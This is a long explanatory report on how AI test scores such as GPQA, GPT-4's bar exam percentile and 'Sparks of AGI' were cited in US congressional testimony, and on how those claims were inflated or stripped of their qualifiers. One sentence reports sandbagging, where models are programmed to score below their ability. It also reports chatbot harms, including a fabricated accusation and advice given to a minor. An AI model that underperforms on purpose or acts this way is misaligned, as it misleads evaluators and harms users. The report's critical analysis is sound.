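# How AI test results have been used in legislative testimony and government statements since 2022

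## How a test score becomes a claim in the public record

AI test results are the scores that AI systems earn on exams, question sets and other fixed tasks. Researchers and companies produce them mainly to compare systems. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, witnesses before the US Congress, legislators and governments have also cited exam results, "sparks" of general intelligence and comparisons with human experts, sometimes to argue for regulating AI and sometimes to argue against it. The reliability of such a claim depends on the test and on how the result was reported before it was cited.

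Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. A benchmark pairs questions with agreed answers and reduces a model's performance to a metric, usually a single number. This makes benchmarks cheap to run and their results easy to quote, and it gives developers a reason to spend money on high scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

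The Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, or GPQA, appears at nearly every stage between laboratory and legislature. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be so hard that a web search is little help. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers set aside clear mistakes identified afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. When the benchmark appeared in 2023, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%.

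### From the technical report to the hearing room

A result usually first appears in a technical report, which gives the score and at least some of the test conditions, such as the exact question set, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. The launch announcement repeats the score under a shorter name. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), an academic paper on what benchmarks can prove, reproduces one such announcement, in which the AI company Anthropic presented GPQA as its measure of graduate-level reasoning. The score was the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. "Reasoning" was the company's interpretation of the score, and it appeared in a row heading, where few readers would question it.

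A score may then reach Congress. Hearings are the main formal way committees gather information early in policymaking, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. A witness before a House committee normally files written testimony before the hearing, often by 24 to 48 hours. Committee staff may then summarise the testimony, draft questions from it and give copies to the press, according to the service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015).

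Written testimony has room for sources and caveats. In December 2025 Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave a House subcommittee thirteen pages of testimony with 32 references. Pannu (2025) wrote in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that results on GPQA and on GPQA Diamond, a subset of its questions, showed that the latest language models "exceed human expert performance in academic subjects including biology". The sentence omits the multiple-choice format, and "academic subjects" is broader than the three sciences tested. But readers can find the benchmark through the references, and the same page names a harder exam on which models did not yet beat experts. Pannu later reports that models were still well short of working as autonomous bioinformaticians.

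Little of that fits into an oral statement. Committees generally ask for a brief summary, commonly five minutes long. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is about 700 words, or roughly one of Pannu's thirteen pages. Witnesses have to leave material out, and footnotes are easy to drop.

Legislators' questions are even shorter. House rules entitle each committee member to five minutes with each witness, but in practice those five minutes usually cover the whole panel, according to an older guide from the House Rules Committee, *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*. With four witnesses, that comes to 75 seconds each, including answers. A member has time to ask whether a model is smarter than someone with a PhD, but hardly any to ask which PhDs it was compared with and on which questions.

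Material also enters the record without a witness there to answer questions about it. At one US House hearing on AI, Representative Burlison submitted Google's article about AlphaEvolve, its coding agent for designing algorithms. The record of the US Senate's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) hearing includes prepared statements from outside groups such as the Consumer Technology Association, and written answers from the witness, Michael Kratsios, to senators' written questions.

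The last step is government documents, some of which are press notices and others of which have legal force. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, which announced the hearing at which Pannu testified, quoted the chairman, John Joyce, on AI's "extraordinary promise" for patient care. The quoted remarks don't mention any test. The EU's AI Act, which has legal force, makes benchmarks one way to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

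### What an oath and a transcript guarantee

A hearing transcript is good evidence of what people said, but not of whether they were right. House transcripts must be verbatim or close to it, and speakers may authorise only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections. A witness who misstates a score therefore cannot change the figure in the published version. The House's "truth in testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to disclose their recent federal grants and contracts, but does not address the accuracy of what they say.

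Which document a reader uses also matters. The US House of Representatives' record of its hearing *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) contains each witness's oral and prepared statements, one after the other. The record with the AlphaEvolve article lists only the oral statements and refers readers to an online repository for the written ones, so someone who quotes from it may never see the more careful version. Printed records can also be slow to appear. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) held a hearing on July 11, 2024, but the printed record is dated 2025.

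Most House committees rarely require witnesses to testify under oath, though sworn testimony is more common at investigative hearings. Under a general federal criminal statute, an unsworn witness who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a committee's investigation or review can still face up to five years in prison. Perjury, which requires an oath or its written equivalent, carries the same maximum sentence.

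Both offences depend on what the speaker knew, so an oath gives some protection against lies but not against honest mistakes. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court has distinguished perjury from false testimony that results from "confusion, mistake, or faulty memory", and has held that a literally true answer cannot be perjury even if it misleads. A witness who truthfully tells a committee that a model outscored PhDs on a science test has not broken the law, even if the members conclude that it can do a scientist's job. Neither has a witness who sincerely repeats an inflated claim from a company's website.

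### Three questions and five kinds of validity

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers three questions for checking the substance of a claim: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the evidence from the test support the claim? Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published the brief on September 24, 2025. The brief condenses *Measurement to Meaning*, by the same group, and adds some advice to governments on testing before deployment.

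A claim based on a test score can be about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence or reasoning, that people can only infer from results. High marks on standardised maths tests are decent evidence that a model will serve as a calculator, but high marks on Math Olympiad problems are much weaker evidence that it is intelligent, because that claim requires a larger inference from the test.

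Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading of a score. It therefore belongs to a claim and a test together, and the same benchmark can be valid for one claim and useless for another. Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds, which are easiest to see in something familiar like a driving test:

- Content validity: the test covers everything relevant. A driving test with no junctions would fail here.
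- Criterion validity: the score agrees with, or predicts, some trusted outside measure. People who pass should go on to have fewer crashes than people who fail.
- Construct validity: the test captures the abstract quality it is supposed to capture. A written quiz on the highway code may mostly measure reading and memory.
- External validity: the result holds in other settings. A pass on dry suburban streets may mean little on an icy mountain road.
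- Consequential validity: people can use the score without causing harm or drawing damaging conclusions. An employer who takes an ordinary licence as proof that someone can handle a lorry has created a danger that the test did not.

The fifth is contested. Some measurement theorists, including Borsboom, hold that a test is valid if it measures the quality in question, and that what people do with the score is a separate issue. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge this view in *Measurement to Meaning* but depart from it because they are concerned with scores that feed into decisions. Their choice makes sense for testimony, since people cite scores before a committee to influence a decision.

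### One benchmark, three claims

*Measurement to Meaning* then applies this to GPQA, with three claims of increasing breadth. It describes its ratings, shown below, as subjective and bases them only on the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Content | Criterion | Construct | External | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution |
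| AI can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |
| AI has general reasoning abilities | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | Caution |

The narrowest claim, which is only about answering questions like those in the test, mostly holds, and construct validity is hardly an issue because the test measures exactly that. Specialists wrote the questions, and experts score far higher than outsiders, which suggests that the questions do test specialised knowledge. Expert accuracy also provides an outside standard. The caution in the last column is that readers may mistake a high score for all-round scientific expertise. When it came out, the GPQA paper described the gap between AI and experts as some protection against that mistake, but noted how fast models were improving. The best models now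 score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so that protection is gone.

According to the paper, nobody had compared GPQA accuracy with results on other multiple-choice science tests, so whether it generalised more widely was unverified. The same researchers' brief for policymakers, a guide to spotting overstatement, omits this qualifier and credits the benchmark with "demonstrating generalization" to other graduate-level assessments. A witness with five minutes to testify could make the same omission.

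The second claim leaves out two limits, the multiple-choice format and the three subjects. Medicine and engineering call for different knowledge, and recognition helps more in picking an option from a list than in writing out an answer. GPQA has no open-ended questions to test the latter. If GPQA scores predicted results on, say, written PhD qualifying exams, that would be good evidence for the claim, and the argument over what GPQA "really" measures would matter much less.

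The third claim is an even broader version of the one in Anthropic's row heading. GPQA cannot separate reasoning from memory, because a model may have learned the facts, or patterns in the questions, during training. The GPQA paper does not compare scores with those on established reasoning tests, and scores on questions from three sciences are weak evidence of ability in logic puzzles, legal argument or philosophy. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the benchmark largely fails to support the claim. Their conclusion leaves open whether AI models can reason, which other evidence may establish.

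Claims can also understate the evidence. By late 2026, GPT-4's 39% was badly out of date as a state-of-the-art score. On September 1, 2026, the top model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard scored 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models because scores had bunched near the ceiling. The two figures come from different question sets, but that hardly explains a 56-point gap. Eriksson and colleagues point to sandbagging as another way results can understate ability. Researchers have shown that developers can program a model to score below its ability on a test.

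Poor reporting makes errors in either direction harder to spot. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on how to evaluate AI, found broad agreement that communication and reporting are weak areas of current practice. Six checks catch most of the trouble:

- Comparison group. Which people did the model beat? GPT-4's 39% on GPQA put it above skilled outsiders and far below experts, so "better than humans" was both true and false. Its percentile on the bar exam likewise moved with the choice of test-takers.
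- Test conditions. Did the model have tools, extra attempts or a list of options to choose from, and did the people?
- Who ran the test. Developers often report their own scores. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA results with its own runs, which had a standard error of about 2 to 3%, so a lead of one point may mean nothing.
- Lost qualifiers. Which words in the technical report or the written testimony are missing from the later version?
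- Age of the result. Models had already passed 90% on one popular benchmark, MMLU, by the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, presented a harder replacement.
- Forecast or finding. Pannu wrote that AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks in the coming years. Take out "may" and "coming years", and a prediction turns into a test result that nobody obtained.

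## Exam scores and the first ChatGPT hearings, early 2023

On March 8, 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a House Oversight subcommittee held the House's first AI hearing of that Congress. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, read a statement on the promise and risks of AI, then said that ChatGPT had written it. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), Mace calls the advances of the previous weeks and months "radical" and "amazing".

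This was a test of sorts, with one task and no scoring rule, and Mace could read the result before deciding whether to use it. It showed that ChatGPT could write a passable opening statement for a congressional hearing. But the statement was mostly a call for AI to be "ethical, transparent, and beneficial to all of society". It made few factual claims, so members could learn little from it about how often ChatGPT got its facts right.

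Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive who chairs the AI policy nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project, made the broadest claim about capability. He told the subcommittee that language models costing $100 million or $200 million to build "appear to have emergent properties" and have "what is technically known as capability overhang", which he explained as "we don't know exactly what they know".

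Researchers usually distinguish an emergent ability, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, from an overhang, which is the gap between what a system can do and what people have so far got it to do. They can measure the first by giving the same task to models of several sizes, and the second by giving one model better instructions. Schmidt cited no such test, though he added that the models know "an awful lot of things that are wrong". His main conclusion was that the United States had to beat China, and he also proposed some disclosure rules for online platforms.

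Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, gave members a reason to be careful with demonstrations like Mace's. He said that ChatGPT can write a convincing answer in which everything is false, and that people tend to make the mistake of thinking of it as human because they can talk to it so easily.

Nobody mentioned an exam result in the opening statements. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days later, along with a long list of them.

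### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

OpenAI advertised GPT-4's "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". The result that drew the most attention was on the bar exam, which most US states require people to pass before practising law.

The bar exam result was also the strangest on the list. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) compared GPT-4's scores with those of the previous model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 rose 80 percentile points on the bar exam, but only 40 on the law school admission test and 36 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It did not improve on GRE writing, and it placed between the 8th and 22nd percentile on an English literature exam for high-school students. Half of the bar exam's marks are for written answers, so one might have expected a more modest result there too.

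The score came from a team outside OpenAI. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a March 2023 draft by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, describes how they gave an early version of the model the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour test that many states share. Two of the four authors worked for Casetext, a legal AI company. LawSites' *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported that Casetext had just launched a legal assistant powered by GPT-4, so the company stood to gain from a good result. The researchers did post the model's written answers online for others to check.

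| Part of the exam | Format | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions, 6 hours | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 6 questions, 3 hours | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test | 2 tasks, 3 hours | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 12 hours | 400 | 297 | 213 |

For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used a full-length practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the real exam. They sent the model one question at a time, tried different prompts and settings, repeated each combination and graded the answers automatically. GPT-4 got 75.7% right on average, compared with about 68% for human candidates and 49.2% for ChatGPT. It did best on contracts, at 88.1%, and fell below the human average in constitutional law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

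The written part left more room for judgement. The researchers split the essay questions from the July 2022 exam into subquestions and submitted them one at a time, because the model then gave more detailed answers. They did much the same with the performance test, in which candidates carry out a lawyer's task using supplied documents. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the model's answers against "good" answers that state bars had published. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance test, where a 4 generally counts as a pass.

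States set their own pass marks, which range from 260 to 273. With 297 points, GPT-4 would have passed in all of them.

### From a footnote to "the top 10%"

The draft of "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam", by Katz and colleagues, was about whether GPT-4 passed and gave its percentile only in a footnote. They used a chart from "a recent exam administration" to put the score at "approaching the 90th percentile". OpenAI described the score as "around the top 10% of test takers" on its research page and as "in the top 10%" in the GPT-4 technical report.

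Each wording is slightly stronger than the one before. A score approaching the 90th percentile is just outside the top 10%. The claim rests on a February 2019 chart from Illinois, where the 90th percentile was 300 points. GPT-4 narrowly missed that mark, with an average of 297 in the draft and the 298 that OpenAI reported. OpenAI nevertheless described the percentiles in its technical report as conservative. Martínez points out that the company gave sources for most of them but not for this one.

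A press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went much further. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), dated the day after the launch, presented the result as proof that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". A bar exam score is weak evidence for such a broad claim about legal ability, because the exam tests general legal principles instead of the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

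### Why the percentile moves

Two days after the Senate hearing of May 16, Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at MIT, posted the first version of his re-evaluation (2023). He first examined the comparison group. The bar examiners do not publish official percentiles, so percentiles have to be estimated, and the February chart from Illinois gives a flattering estimate.

Many people who fail the exam in July try again in February. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeaters, who tend to score lower than first-time takers. The state's median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart and about 282 on the July 2018 chart. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

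| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes directly from the 2018 Illinois chart. Nobody publishes the distribution of first-time scores, so for the two rows below it Martínez assumed a bell curve. The official average for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part is 143.8 out of 200, and the examiners scale the written part to match, so the average for the whole exam is 287.6. Martínez estimated the spread from New York's pass rate, and the resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average and higher than about 62% of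 first-time scores on that curve.

The drop to the 45th percentile among people who passed is simple arithmetic. Take 100 first-time candidates. GPT-4 beats 62 of them, but 31 of those 62 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and never become lawyers on that attempt. Remove them and 69 candidates remain, of whom GPT-4 beats 31. That is 45%, with exactly the same answers on exactly the same exam. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, which is the value its own table lists for a score of 300.)

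The right comparison group depends on the claim. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez suggested that first-time candidates are the fairest general comparison, and that comparisons with actual lawyers should use people who passed. The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% is wrong for both groups.

GPT-4 did worst on the written part, where its score is also least certain. Official graders are trained and work from a detailed guide to each question. They first mark a shared set of 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they agree on standards. Katz and colleagues did not report using a guide or trained bar examiners, and the two of them who marked the answers knew which came from a model. Martínez calculated that if their marks were nine points too generous, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the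 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written part.

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues concede some of this in the published version of the study, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). They acknowledge that they could not replicate the official grading process, and say they tried to mark conservatively. Outside reviewers gave marks as high as theirs or higher. Katz and colleagues wrote in the draft that these reviewers had received "blinded samples" of the answers, but the phrase in the published version is "selected samples", which leaves open who chose them and how.

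None of this undermines the finding that GPT-4 passed. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so it would have failed only if the graders had been badly wrong. Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part 50 times and got 75.6%, almost identical to the original 75.7%.

Katz and Bommarito also stood by the 90th percentile when Martínez's paper appeared. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the figure was conservative because they had discarded some high essay scores and their comparison group took the exam before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Discarding high scores could make 297 an underestimate, but it does not make February candidates a better comparison group. The pandemic does not explain the gap either, because the July chart Martínez used was from 2018.

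Test conditions also affected the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez gave it hardly any instructions, and 79.5% with worked examples and a carefully written prompt. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this part of the exam. The original result was therefore not an upper limit, as Katz and colleagues had said in their draft.

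They ended the 2024 version by asking whether newer models such as Gemini or Claude 2 would do better. All of these models are now old. The rise in GPQA scores since GPT-4 suggests that GPT-4's bar exam percentile reflects AI performance in early 2023 and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### More headlines than testimony

The percentile spread quickly in the press. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the word "nearing", which many outlets dropped. Forbes wrote that GPT-4 "beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar". Reuters began its report on the dispute by noting that the AI had outperformed nine out of ten human test-takers.

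At the Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, two months after GPT-4's launch, nobody mentioned an exam score in the opening statements or during the first six senators' questioning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't mention one in his written testimony either, although it described GPT-4 at length and the bar exam result was among the company's best advertisements. At the two early hearings, people supported their arguments with live demonstrations, anecdotes, a research paper and safety statistics.

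Legislators also made claims about AI outside hearings. In late March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to do this and that it had decided to teach itself. The most likely source is a talk given that month by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, which included a very similar line about models silently teaching themselves research-grade chemistry.

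AI researchers objected at once. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Murphy that every sentence of his description was incorrect. The post was partly true in that OpenAI's engineers did not write rules of chemistry into the model. But they did train it on an enormous amount of text, some of it about chemistry, and it learned to predict that text along with the rest, without deciding to. Murphy's claim resembles Schmidt's about "emergent properties", except that Murphy also attributed an intention to the model. Like Schmidt, he gave no test result showing how advanced the chemistry was.

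### Demonstrations and counter-examples on May 16

The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the Senate hearing by playing a recording about the dangers of unregulated technology in what sounded like his own voice. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, hearing transcript, 2024).

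The voice clone was rather good evidence about impersonation because it showed that someone could copy a senator's voice from public recordings. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. The demonstration did not test how many listeners the clone would fool, which would take an experiment with real and fake clips.

Blumenthal drew a second, weaker conclusion from it. When he asked ChatGPT why it had chosen those themes, it cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights, and he called this "apparent reasoning" impressive. The word "apparent" is important because a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

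Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, mentioned that someone could sketch an idea for a website on a napkin and get functioning code. This probably comes from OpenAI's launch demonstration in March, in which GPT-4 turned a photo of a hand-drawn notebook page into a simple working website. Because a company chooses what to show at a launch, the demonstration establishes that the model can do this at least once, but not how often it succeeds or how complicated a website it can build. Durbin presented it only as an example of AI's potential, along with finding new drugs.

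Other senators had run their own small trials. Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and recognised the result as a version of "Simple Man", which she used to press Altman on copyright. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and ChatGPT's draft directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address it had made up. Each trial showed a real problem, but one answer isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

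Josh Hawley was the only senator to base a question on a measured research result. He cited a paper by researchers at MIT and Google on whether language models can predict public opinion. According to Hawley's summary, a model adapted to the news that a particular group consumes could predict how that group would answer survey questions.

Hawley called the accuracy "remarkable" without giving a figure, then asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. That goes well beyond the paper as he described it, which had tested whether a model could predict how a group would answer a survey but not whether it could change how people vote. Altman did not point this out. He agreed that the risk was serious and broadened it to the "more general ability of these models to manipulate, to persuade".

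Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, cited a more relevant study, which found that writing with an opinionated language model changes users' views. He told senators that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

Marcus spent most of his statement describing failures of AI systems. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. An open-source model seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide. Another system had advised someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on what to tell her parents so that they would not find out she was going away with a man of 31.

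Marcus's cases, like the demonstrations, could refute a general claim but could not show how often a system succeeds or fails. One false accusation is enough to refute a claim that a system is reliable, and one working website is enough to refute a claim that it cannot code. His cases also involved several systems, so senators could not use them to compare GPT-4 with anything else.

During questions, Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models, and all the witnesses who addressed the idea liked it. Marcus added that the more of a test's material a model's training data contains, the less the test shows about how the model would do on something new. Without knowing what is in the data, outsiders cannot tell how good a benchmark is.

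Katz and colleagues had to ask OpenAI to check whether the questions in their bar exam study had been in GPT-4's training data, because only OpenAI could look. The company found no sign of them, which is reassuring, but it was checking a test of its own product.

### The percentages in Altman's testimony

Altman did bring numbers to the hearing, but they were about safety. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, gives three in writing:

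- GPT-4 is 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.
- It refuses such requests more than 99% of the time.
- It is 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

The 82% is a relative figure, meaning that GPT-4 answers 18 disallowed requests for every 100 that GPT-3.5 would have answered. A reader cannot tell whether GPT-4 is safe without knowing what share of disallowed requests GPT-3.5 answered.

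| Disallowed requests GPT-3.5 answers, out of 1,000 | Requests GPT-4 answers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 90 |
| 50 | 9 |
| 5 | about 1 |

All three rows show an 82% reduction. In the top row, GPT-4 would still produce forbidden material almost one time in ten. In the bottom row, GPT-3.5 already produced it so rarely that the improvement hardly matters.

If GPT-4 refuses more than 99% of disallowed requests, it answers fewer than 10 in 1,000. If both figures come from the same test, GPT-3.5 must have answered fewer than about 56 in 1,000, since an 82% reduction from 56 leaves about 10. The true figures would then be close to the middle row or below it. A senator could have worked this out, but only by combining numbers from two parts of the testimony. The refusal rate is in the section on safety practices, with a reference to OpenAI's system card, which describes GPT-4's risks. The 82%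 figure is in the section on children's safety and has no reference.

"Disallowed content" covers everything that OpenAI's policies forbid, including hateful and violent material, so the figure is not specifically about children or what they ask.

A refusal rate above 99% depends on which requests the testers used. People who want forbidden content often rephrase a request until it works, and a test made up of direct requests would miss this. With a million disallowed requests, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 answers that OpenAI did not want its model to give. Altman acknowledged in the same passage that the models could still produce disallowed or inaccurate material.

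The 40% figure has a similar problem, because it is a relative gain and doesn't show how often GPT-4 was wrong. If GPT-3.5 was factual half the time, then GPT-4 was factual 70% of the time and still got three answers in ten wrong. The GPT-4 technical report put the gain at 19 percentage points on factuality tests that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. If that is the same improvement, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%. "40% more likely to produce factual content" sounds much better than "wrong a third of the time on hard questions", although both could describe the same result. Neither figure is an error rate for everyday use, where most questions are easier.

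OpenAI's product page for GPT-4 had qualified both the 82% and the 40% figures with the words "on our internal evaluations". Altman's testimony cites that page elsewhere but omits the qualifier. With it, senators would have known that the company had designed the tests, run them on its own products and reported the results. The numbers may well be accurate, but the committee could not check them.

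In his spoken statement, Altman left out the percentages and made a broader claim. He told the senators under oath that GPT-4 was more likely to respond helpfully and truthfully, and to refuse harmful requests, than "any other widely deployed model of similar capability". The figures in his written testimony were only for GPT-4 and OpenAI's previous model, and he offered no data comparing GPT-4 with competitors' models.

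## "Sparks of AGI" and human-level claims before the Senate, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, two months before Altman testified, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck made a much larger claim about GPT-4 in a 155-page paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed test for it. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quoted the researchers' view that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards AGI" and noted that the paper had just resurfaced in a New York Times story. That story ran on May 16, the day of Altman's hearing.

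"Sparks of AGI" said that GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in fields from mathematics to law and psychology, and that its results were "strikingly close to human-level performance", as The Decoder reported. This claim of human parity depends on which people the researchers had in mind and how they compared them with GPT-4.

### What the Microsoft researchers tested

Bubeck described the method on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). His team distrusted standard benchmarks, partly because they were too easy for GPT-4 and partly because its training data might have included the answers. Google had put a hidden code in its BIG-bench test collection so that researchers could tell whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

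Exams designed for humans had a different problem, because they leave out abilities that human candidates can be expected to have. GPT-4 did better than every human user of one website on mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon. But an interviewer has no reason to check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not remember it. Bubeck said it would be "a little bit misleading" to conclude that Amazon could hire it.

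The team made up tasks that were unlikely to be online. The best known was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for coding diagrams. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a crude but recognisable one. According to the New York Times story, which Deccan Herald republished as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, the researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top. Other tasks included a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president.

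The horn task is the most informative of these because it works as a small experiment. A model that had merely copied a drawing could not necessarily identify which lines of code made the horn. Apart from that, the tasks have the same weakness as the senators' demonstrations on May 16. They also don't show how people would have done.

Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. A person asked which single digit to change in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to get a different total would try the digits in turn, he said, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random. Once it had made a mistake, it kept producing arguments for it. He added that it could not discover anything new, such as a proof that mathematicians had failed to find.

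In the same interview, though, he called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding". Later results count against this. GPT-4o, a successor released in 2024, ranked at the 11th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest website. These competitors are better than most programmers, and contests are only one kind of coding, but a superhuman coder should not rank below nearly 90% of them.

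### Critics and an experiment nobody could repeat

Outsiders could not check the paper's results. Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output, and the company said that the public version was less powerful. Getting a worse drawing from the public version with the unicorn prompt therefore did not refute the paper's results.

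Bubeck said that his team didn't know exactly what data GPT-4 had trained on. He was still sure that the model had not copied its drawing of a unicorn, because he thought nobody would bother to draw one in TikZ, and he said that further experiments had confirmed this. Marcus, who would testify beside Altman two months later, called "Sparks of AGI" a press release "masquerading as science" and argued that nobody could seriously test its main claim while OpenAI kept the training data secret.

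Marcus also objected that the claim was so open to interpretation that a calculator might count as an early, incomplete AGI. This is a little unfair, because the paper argued that GPT-4 could do many different things, while a calculator does only one. But he was right that without an agreed test, even a large number of clever answers can't settle whether a system is partway to AGI.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He noted that the Microsoft researchers admitted in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal, and might not meet the standards of rigorous evaluation. Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) quotes a more mixed verdict that Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois gave in Wired. She said the paper showed "some interesting phenomena"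 and then made "some really over-the-top claims". That seems about right, since the phenomena were real but did not fully support the title's claim. Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said they chose the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

### How "sparks" reached the Senate

The phrase "sparks of AGI" entered the Senate's record on July 25, 2023, in written testimony by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for a hearing on how to regulate AI. Russell wrote that a "distinguished team" at Microsoft had spent several months evaluating GPT-4 and claimed to see sparks of AGI in it, while another distinguished team had derided language models as no more than "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without understanding them (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell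 Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

Russell presented the disputed claim fairly but left out some useful facts. He did not mention that the Microsoft team had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 and had called its own approach informal. He also did not mention Microsoft's large financial stake in OpenAI, which Senator Josh Hawley raised at the same hearing for other reasons. The "parrots" phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which predates GPT-4 and concerns how language models work in general, whereas the Microsoft team studied one model.

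Russell himself thought nobody knew where language models lay between a page torn from a book, which displays intelligent words without being intelligent, and an intelligent human. He thought they were probably a piece of the AGI puzzle but not AGI in themselves, and he gave testable reasons. The models had no memory beyond the text in front of them. They could not deliberate for long before answering, because each input passed through a fixed number of layers of computation. They still got multi-digit addition wrong after seeing millions of examples.

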